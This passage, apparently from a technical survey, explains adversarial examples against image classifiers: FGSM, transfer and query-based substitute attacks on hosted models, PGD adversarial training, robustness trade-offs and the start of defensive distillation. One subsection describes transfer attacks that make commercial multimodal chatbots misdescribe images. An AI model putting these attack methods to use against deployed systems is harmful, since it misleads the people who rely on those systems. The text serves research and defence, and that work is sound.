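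Penalising large weights helped a little, as it had with spam filters. Fooling a linear classifier trained with a very strong penalty took changes more than twice as large as fooling one trained with a weak penalty, but the stronger penalty also raised the error on unaltered digits from 7.4% to 20%.

### The same pictures fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each network has its own weak points, created by chance during training. They split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different designs, on the first half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the second. Then they made adversarial examples for A and tested them on B and C.

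| Pictures shown | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest changes that fool A (about 0.06 per pixel) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The first row is weak evidence of transfer to C, which misclassified about 2% of unaltered digits anyway. But a minimal change only just crosses A's boundary, and C's boundary needn't be in exactly the same place. The enlarged changes are a fairer test, and they caused C to misclassify 43% of the digits even though it was trained on none of A's training data.

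Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suggested that adversarial examples might lie in pockets of extremely low probability, scattered among ordinary images as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. That would explain why test sets never contain them even though a search always finds one nearby. It doesn't explain why an example made for one network can also fool another, since two networks are unlikely to have the same tiny pockets.

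### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) proposed a much simpler cause in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, first released in December 2014. A linear model sums its inputs, so tiny changes to enough of them add up to a large change in its output.

Take a model with the score w · x. A change δ shifts the score by w · δ, the sum of all the products wᵢδᵢ. Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so no product can exceed ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches that maximum everywhere by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative:

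δ = ε sign(w), which shifts the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. (The attacker of the Android malware detector had one total budget and did best by spending it all on the largest weight. Here every input has an allowance of its own, so the attacker uses all of them.)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the shift is 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. If the score is the log-odds of a class, that's enough to take its probability from 0.5% to 99.5%. The same m and ε on an MNIST digit, with 784 pixels, give a shift of only 0.055. (The comparison assumes that the weights don't get smaller as the inputs get more numerous.)

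Random noise has almost no effect because the changes to different pixels mostly cancel out. If the attacker picks each sign by tossing a coin and all the weights have size 0.01, the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.027. That is nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from well-chosen signs, although every pixel changes by the same amount in both cases.

### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough. Designers build them largely from linear or nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Close to a picture x, one can therefore approximate the loss J by a straight line:

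J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

The last term has the same form as w · δ, with the input gradient in place of the weights, so the same argument gives the best change:

δ = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is FGSM. It needs one gradient computation, where L-BFGS needs many.

The best-known adversarial example comes from this paper. GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look identical. Goodfellow explains in a later blog post, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, that the change is too small to appear in an ordinary 8-bit image. The attacker therefore needs the unusual ability to give the network more precise numbers than such an image file contains.

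The MNIST attacks allowed much larger changes, with ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read the altered ones. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

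Linear attacks that need little computation work well on deep networks. This is evidence for the linear explanation of adversarial examples, but it doesn't prove that linearity is the main cause, and researchers later tested other explanations.

### Training against a known worst case

For logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst case. With labels y = +1 or −1, ordinary training minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + b))). The quantity y(w · x + b) is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. An attacker with budget ε can lower it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, so the loss under attack is

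log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b)))

(The formula printed in the paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is right only for y = +1.)

Suppose w = (2, −1), b = 0, and the input x = (0.5, 0.2) has the label +1. The margin is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. With ε = 0.1, the attacker moves the input to (0.4, 0.3) and the margin drops to 0.5, so the model still classifies it correctly. With ε = 0.3, the input becomes (0.2, 0.5), the margin is −0.1, and the model misclassifies it. The loss rises from 0.37 to 0.47 and then to 0.74. Since ‖w‖₁ = 3, the attacker can change the model's answer with any ε above 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

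Minimising this loss is adversarial training with a formula in place of the attack. It resembles the common practice of adding a penalty on ‖w‖₁ to the loss, except that the penalty is inside the logarithm. Once the model classifies an input with a margin of, say, 8, subtracting 0.3 from the margin hardly changes the loss, while an ordinary penalty would keep shrinking the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well on MNIST, while an ordinary penalty on the first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data.

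### The first practical adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples. They mixed a pool of them into the training data and continually replaced part of the pool. This brought the error of a small MNIST network below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best alternative they mention. The method helped only when they also altered the outputs of the network's inner layers, and generating each example required an L-BFGS search.

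FGSM made the procedure cheap. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixed loss:

α J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) set α = 0.5, so that the original picture and its altered copy counted equally in the training loss, and didn't try other values. The developer makes new altered copies at every training step, so the attack is always based on the network's current weights.

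They compared this with ordinary training and with two kinds of random noise, testing each maxout network on FGSM examples:

| Training | Error on FGSM examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Random noise, +ε or −ε on each pixel | 86.2% |
| Random noise, anywhere from −ε to ε | 90.4% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% |

The noise runs show that randomly disturbing the training pictures is not enough. This result fits the linear argument, in which random changes mostly cancel out, so training on them does little to prepare the network for changes that all push the same way. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident when it made mistakes, with an average confidence of 81.4%.

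Adversarial training also lowered the error on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84% for the original maxout design. A larger network had an error of 1.14% with ordinary training because it fitted its training data too closely. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.78% over five runs.

This benefit didn't carry over to photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on one-step adversarial examples, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. They suggest that adversarial training limits overfitting, which helps on a small dataset like MNIST, but ImageNet networks of the time already struggled to fit their training data.

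### Why 17.9% was too good

The test that produced the 17.9% error rate used FGSM, the same one-step attack used in training. FGSM tries only one point within the budget, so the worst-case error rate is at least 17.9% and a better attack could raise it.

In the 2014 paper, adversarial examples made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while FGSM examples made with full knowledge of the trained network's weights fooled it only 17.9% of the time. This suggested a problem, because an attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, took the result as a hint that adversarially trained networks remain open to black-box attacks.

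A network trained on FGSM examples can achieve low loss on them by resisting every change within the budget. It can also do so by developing sharp bends in the loss around each picture, so that the gradient there is a poor guide for an attack and FGSM produces weak examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues tested for it by taking a small random step away from the picture before computing the gradient, while keeping the same total budget. This raised the error of an ImageNet network trained with one-step examples from 26.6% to 64.8%, and that of one FGSM-trained MNIST network from 4.3% to 40.6%.

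Kurakin and colleagues found a second reason the test can overstate a network's robustness. FGSM uses the correct label to build its example, and the change it makes is so predictable that a network can learn to read the label from it. They found that this had happened on only 79 of 10,000 test digits for the 2014 MNIST network, so it explains little of the 17.9%. Multi-step attacks were far more effective. When the largest changes were allowed, their own ImageNet network correctly classified 73.9% of one-step examples but only 1.5% of multi-step ones.

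### Attacking a model through its answers

Linearity may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Two models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that follows the signs of one model's weights also matches many of the signs in the other. If all weights have the same size and 60% of the signs agree, the second model's score shifts by 60% − 40% = 20% of the full amount. In the example above, that is 2.1 instead of 10.5, which is still nearly 80 times the typical effect of random noise.

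Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether models that misclassify the same adversarial example also give it the same wrong label. When their maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an example, they gave it the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a very different, local kind of model, the figure was only 54.3%.

Attacks through a substitute model rely on transfer. For their attack on PDF detectors, Biggio and colleagues had needed a labelled training set of their own. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed the need for one by having the target label the data. Their attacker sees only the target's final answers, and proceeds as follows:

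1. Collect a few pictures of the right general kind and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a substitute network on these labels.
3. For each picture, use the substitute's gradient to find the direction in which its score for that label changes fastest, and move the picture a small step that way. This doubles the set with new pictures that are informative about where the answer changes.
4. Ask the target to label the new pictures, and repeat from step 2.
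5. Run FGSM on the finished substitute and send the results to the target.

The first target was a network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers on data its customers uploaded. The researchers uploaded MNIST and got back a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but no information about its design. Starting from 150 digits and running six rounds, they trained a substitute that was 81.2% accurate, but MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on the substitute with ε = 0.3. When they started instead from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute was 67% accurate and MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the examples. A less accurate substitute can still work if its outputs change in roughly the same directions as the target's.

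They repeated the attack on similar services from Amazon and Google, using logistic regression as the substitute model and only 800 queries. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the examples and Google's 88.94%.

These figures show that hiding a model's weights is a poor defence, but they don't show that Amazon's or Google's own products were this easy to fool. The models were ordinary digit classifiers that were remotely hosted, and a perturbation budget of 0.3 is large. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers train the Google service on their own data, unlike Google's ready-made image recogniser.

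The substitute can also be a different kind of model from the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, made adversarial digits for logistic regression and found that a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them and a decision tree 87.42%. Their deep network was the most resistant, misclassifying at most 38.27% of the examples made for any other kind of model.

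Adversarial training gave mixed protection. Papernot and colleagues trained one MNIST network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it at ε = 0.3. White-box FGSM fooled it 10.12% of the time, and examples made using a substitute model fooled it 38.54% of the time. A network trained at ε = 0.3 resisted both attacks at the same ε, with error rates of about 1%. A defender who tests only with white-box FGSM therefore can't tell whether examples from a substitute would fool the network more often.

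### Transfer in 2026

Attackers can now skip the queries, because good substitute models are free to download. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures within an L∞ limit using three open versions of CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in a common space. Their attack pushes a picture's representation towards that of a different target picture and its captions. It uses several of CLIP's later layers instead of just the last, and favours changes that work consistently across all three versions. They sent nothing to the commercial models while making the pictures, yet ten of those models described the target scene 77.1% of the time on average, including 77.2% for GPT-5.4 and 81.6% for Claude 4.6. An earlier method averaged 36.2% with the same three substitutes. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models.

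*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a similar attack that succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes another altered picture of a panda, which chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described as a dog when used through their ordinary web pages.

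## Adversarial training with a strong attack, from 2017

A network trained on FGSM examples can withstand FGSM and still fail against an attack that takes many small steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks on examples from such a multi-step attack. Most later work on robust image classifiers builds on their method. They assumed a white-box, untargeted attacker who can change every pixel value directly by up to ε.

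### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues began with what a developer wants, which is a network whose loss stays low even under the worst permitted change:

minimise over θ the average of [ max J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The average runs over pictures x and their correct labels y. This is the same kind of min-max problem as for the Android malware detector, but a deep network has no simple formula for the inner maximum. FGSM training estimates it with a single step. (Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied them in the 1930s and 1940s.)

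If a developer could make this quantity almost zero, no permitted change would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used. In practice, the developer has to use an attack to find a harmful change and hope that no other change within the budget is much worse.

### Why the attack can train the weights

The worst δ may change whenever the developer changes the weights. By Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result in optimisation, the developer can ignore this change when working out which direction to move the weights, provided that the loss is smooth in the weights and there is a single worst perturbation δ\*. The gradient of the maximum loss is then the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ\*, with δ\* held fixed.

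We can check this with the linear model used earlier to illustrate FGSM, with w = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.2) and label +1. With ε = 0.1, the worst altered input is (0.4, 0.3). If we hold that input fixed, the margin rises at rates of 0.4 and 0.3 as the two weights increase. The exact worst-case margin, w · x − 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂|), rises at the same rates, 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

Deep networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Many of their units output zero for any negative input, so the loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues reasonably dismiss this, since training almost never lands exactly on a kink. The more serious problem is that an attack on a deep network finds a *local* maximum, which is worse for the network than any nearby change but perhaps not the worst in the whole budget. They argue that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the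 true one, so training makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. The argument doesn't cover the rest of the budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which using the wrong δ produces a gradient of zero, which stops training.

When several perturbations are equally bad, a step against the gradient at one of them can also raise the maximum loss, although Mădry and colleagues state that the gradient at any of them shows how to lower it. Suppose the loss has slopes of (3, 1) in the two weights under one perturbation and (−1, 1) under another, and that both losses are equal. A step of 0.1 against the first gradient lowers the weights by 0.3 and 0.1. The first loss falls by 1.0 but the second rises by 0.2, so the maximum rises. Lowering only the second weight would reduce both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial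 Robustness* (2024) describes this problem and a 2023 algorithm that addresses it by combining the gradients from several adversarial examples.

The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not prove that it works. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise notes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" but that the training works well in practice. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

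### Projected gradient descent

Their attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). For one picture x with an L∞ budget ε, a step size α and K steps, it works as follows:

1. Set each number in δ to a random value between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ.
3. Add α to each number in δ where the gradient is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
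4. Cut any number in δ that exceeds the budget back to ε or −ε, and keep the pixel values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are complete.

Step 4 is the projection. If a pixel starts unchanged, with a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.2, the first step brings the change to 0.2. The second would bring it to 0.4, so the attacker cuts it back to 0.3. If the gradient at the new point has the opposite sign, the third step brings the change down to 0.1. FGSM would have changed the pixel by 0.3 in a single step, with no later step to correct it.

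(For an L2 budget, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation instead of cutting each number separately. A perturbation of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so a budget of 0.25 halves it to (0.15, 0.2).)

The training loop puts this attack inside ordinary training:

1. Take a small batch of training pictures.
2. Run PGD on each picture against the current weights.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered pictures and their correct labels.
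4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Discard the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

The network trains only on altered pictures, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had given altered and unaltered ones equal weight. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3 for MNIST, and 7 steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

To see how close PGD comes to the worst case, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test pictures. The runs ended at many different places, but with almost the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find anything much worse. They acknowledge that the runs could all miss the same hard-to-reach maxima because they used the same method, so the evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests. Because so many maxima have nearly equal loss, near-ties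 are also probably common, and these can mislead the training step.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. It got 93.2% right under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% when the attacker used 100 steps and kept the best of 20 random starts. An ordinary network of the same design got 99.2% of unaltered digits right but only 6.4% under FGSM, a much weaker attack.

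The CIFAR-10 results show the difference between one-step and multi-step training. All three networks in this table have the same design:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network did better on FGSM examples than on unaltered images, a sign that it had learned to infer the label from the predictable perturbation. It did worse than the ordinary network against PGD.

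The PGD-trained network was also hard to attack without access to its weights. PGD examples made on an ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy. Examples made on a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2%.

MNIST was an unusually easy case. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the network, they found that only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and that each set pixels darker than a threshold to zero. Small changes to pixels well below the threshold therefore had no effect. This works for digits that are nearly pure black and white, but photographs have important detail at every brightness. Accuracy also dropped sharply soon after the budget ε exceeded the 0.3 used in training. When the researchers built similar filters into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test picture, so the filters alone didn't explain the robustness.

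### Why robust networks need to be larger

If each training picture is a point, its budget is a small box around that point. Adversarial training needs a boundary that separates the boxes, rather than just the points as in ordinary training. A straight line that separates the points may not separate the boxes, so the network may need to represent a more complicated boundary.

The smallest MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues tried learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training it gave the same answer for every picture. Larger networks did learn with PGD training, and the loss on adversarial examples kept falling as the networks grew.

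On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider helped PGD-trained networks recover accuracy on ordinary images much more than it helped them resist attack. Their clean accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, while their accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

### The cost of the attack steps

An attack of K steps requires K gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so with seven steps, each update takes eight instead of one. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran the public CIFAR-10 training code of Mądry and colleagues on a single graphics card, which took about 83 hours.

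They then applied two common methods for speeding up ordinary training: lower-precision arithmetic, and a step size that rises and then falls, which lets the network train in fewer passes through the data. With these methods, seven-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes. They also used a different network, so the two methods don't explain the whole difference. One-step training took 6.3 minutes. A single pass through the data took 105 seconds with seven steps and 25 seconds with one, close to the fourfold difference expected from eight computations against two.

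Another method, "free" adversarial training, uses the same gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. It reached the same accuracy in 17.4 minutes, because each pass required less computation but the method needed many more passes.

### The sudden failure of one-step training

One-step training had a reputation for being useless against PGD, so its success here was a surprise. Wong and colleagues found that small details of the attack made the difference. They tested each CIFAR-10 network with a 50-step PGD attack, using the best of ten starts and a budget of 8/255:

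| One-step attack used in training | Unaltered pictures | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at zero, step of 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In these failures, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training, even on the training pictures, while clean accuracy stays high. Wong and colleagues call this "catastrophic overfitting". A developer can limit the damage by regularly running PGD on a few training pictures and stopping when accuracy collapses. This gave the version that starts at zero 38.86% accuracy under PGD.

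They suggested that the network needs to train on varied perturbations. An attack that starts at zero changes a pixel by the full ε or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different explanation. FGSM treats the loss as a straight line, which is more accurate for small changes, and a random start makes the changes smaller on average. With a step of ε, half the pixels end up at the limit and the rest change by half that on average, so the average change is 0.75ε. With a step of 2ε, every pixel ends up at the limit wherever it started.

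Both explanations fit the table, but the second fits later evidence better. At a budget of 16/255, training with a random start still produces varied perturbations, yet *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports only 22.24% accuracy under PGD, against 30.65% for ten-step training. Longer training also brings the failure back. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Wong and colleagues used only 15 passes in their fast runs, which ended before the collapse could happen.

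Even when it works, one-step training isn't quite as good as seven-step training, which reached 50.69% in the test above with the same speed-ups and more time.

### Robustness that declines with more training

Developers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new pictures tends to keep improving or at least stay level. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and found that prolonged multi-step adversarial training gradually makes the network less robust on new pictures. The share of test pictures misclassified under PGD reached a low of 43.2% soon after the first planned cut in the step size for the weights, then rose to 51.4% by the end, even though the loss on adversarial versions of the training pictures kept falling.

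They call this robust overfitting. Unlike the collapse of one-step training, it leaves the network robust on its training pictures. It occurred on all four datasets they tried and was worst on ImageNet, where, with a budget of 4/255, the error under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

Larger networks still overfitted. Penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training pictures reduced the problem, but none worked better than stopping training early. Only adding unlabelled pictures sometimes produced a better network, though the results varied widely during training.

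The best figures are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop training. A developer should use a separate set of images for that choice.

### Choosing between clean and robust accuracy

PGD training reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave developers a way to control this loss. They split the errors under attack into two parts: pictures that the network gets wrong anyway, and pictures that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary between classes. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

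minimise the average of [ loss(f(x), y) + β max loss(f(x), f(x + δ)) over permitted δ ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the unaltered and altered pictures, whatever the correct label is. β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the weight of this penalty. The attack has to start slightly away from x, because the difference is smallest at x itself and its gradient there is zero.

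On CIFAR-10, with a fairly small network and a budget of 0.031, or just under 8/255, they found:

| β | Unaltered pictures | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

A wider network trained with TRADES at β = 6 reached 84.92% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 56.61% under PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Rice and colleagues showed that plain PGD training does just as well if the developer stops it early. The published TRADES result had relied on early stopping too. TRADES mainly adds control over the balance between accuracy on unaltered pictures and robustness.

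The second term doesn't use the label, so training can also include unlabelled pictures. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version in which an ordinary network first labels a second set of pictures, and the robust network then trains on both sets.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that for some kinds of data, no training method could avoid the trade-off, even with unlimited examples. They prove it for a made-up dataset with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has two kinds of feature:

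- One strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the other 5%.
- Each of d weak features is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

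An attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the other label, and a classifier that relies on them is right less than 1% of the time. The attack hardly affects the strong feature, because flipping its sign would take a much larger change. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

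No classifier can do well on both measures. Suppose one has 99% clean accuracy. In 5% of unaltered inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak ones to the right label. The classifier can get at most a fifth of these wrong, since that uses up its 1% of errors. So when the two kinds of feature disagree, it must follow the weak ones at least four times in five. Under attack, the features disagree in 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19%, correct. With 96% clean accuracy, the same reasoning gives a limit of 76%.

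*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker doesn't make proper adversarial examples. Anyone who knew how the data was generated would usually give the altered input the other label too, so the attack arguably changes the right answer. The objection is sound for the synthetic data. It's less clearly sound for photographs, where a person's judgement determines the label. A faint pattern might predict that label well without a person noticing it, and an attacker could reverse the pattern without changing what the person sees.

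*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that real image sets don't resemble the made-up one. If pictures from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, their boxes don't overlap, and some classifier can be right everywhere inside them. The paper finds that standard image sets are separated enough for this, and calls the trade-off "not intrinsic" for them. But training won't necessarily find such a classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had similarly said that networks may rely on fragile features even where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.

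The loss of accuracy may also come from using a class of models that isn't complex enough, a view that *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) attributes to Nakkiran. The wide CIFAR-10 network fits this explanation, since its clean accuracy is much better.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a weaker requirement, training a network to withstand all but a small share of the permitted perturbations. This reduces the loss of accuracy and takes much less computation than adversarial training. It suits random disturbances, but an attacker would look for the perturbations that the network wasn't trained to withstand.

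The proof shows that the trade-off can be inherent, but nobody has shown that it is inherent for photographs. The best evidence on photographs is the extent to which improved training has reduced the trade-off.

### More data, larger networks and a limit near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 improves with size. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million pictures from image generators, and fitted the results with a formula of this kind:

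loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E, which scaling cannot remove. In their version, E and B also depend on the quality of the generated pictures.

According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one percentage point. Their largest run reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Both figures are far above those of 2017, so robustness does not require losing as much accuracy as Mądry and colleagues did.

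They forecast that even with perfect training pictures, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the advanced graphics processors of the time. Their best network took over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of up to a billion. It is good evidence that scaling up the 2024 methods won't solve the problem, but because it assumes the same kind of network and training method throughout, it is weak evidence about what better methods could do.

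They suspected that some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels. Three members of the team, along with GPT-4, looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under attack, and judged 727 of them invalid because they had become unrecognisable or clearly showed a different class. Assuming that people would classify all the remaining test pictures correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

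Three researchers from the same team are a small sample, and the close match may be partly luck. But the finding matters when reading a leaderboard, because changing pixels by up to 8/255 in such tiny pictures sometimes changes the right answer. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so most of the gap remains.

### Robust and ordinary models compared in 2026

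Papers on robust models seldom say how accurate an ordinary model would be. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, makes that comparison for 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. In this table, the gaps are differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test | Models | Most robust model: clean / robust accuracy | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
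| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% / 75.28% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% / 87.28% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% / 44.78% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% / 62.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

(CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

The last column is the better measure of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified images, because the best ordinary models also have better designs and often more training data. It covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design. For most of the others, Bunzel substitutes a similar design, but this goes wrong on CIFAR-100, where the baseline for the most robust model, 95.34%, is a similar network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier test.

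The averages also include many old models. On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, the ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. A system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one has the smallest gap of any model in that test, at 4.27 points.

The 75.28% record belongs to MeanSparse, a 2024 model with the same network design as the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so either progress on these tests has slowed or researchers have moved on to other problems.

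High scores on these tests also don't mean that models classify pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet models strongly disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four models used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time. This is weak evidence, because when two models give opposite answers, exactly one must match the person's choice. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that weren't involved in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

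## Defences that failed against adapted attacks, and defences with a proof

Adversarial training is slow and lowers clean accuracy, so many researchers have looked for defences without these drawbacks. Most stopped the attacks their developers tried but failed against attacks designed to break them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. In most of these cases, the attacker has white-box access, knows the defence and can set pixel values directly.

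### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed one of the best-known failures, defensive distillation, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Distillation trains one network to copy the output probabilities of another. A classifier computes these probabilities in a last step called softmax, from one score per class. The scores are called logits, written z. Defensive distillation adds a temperature T to this step:

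probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The method has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
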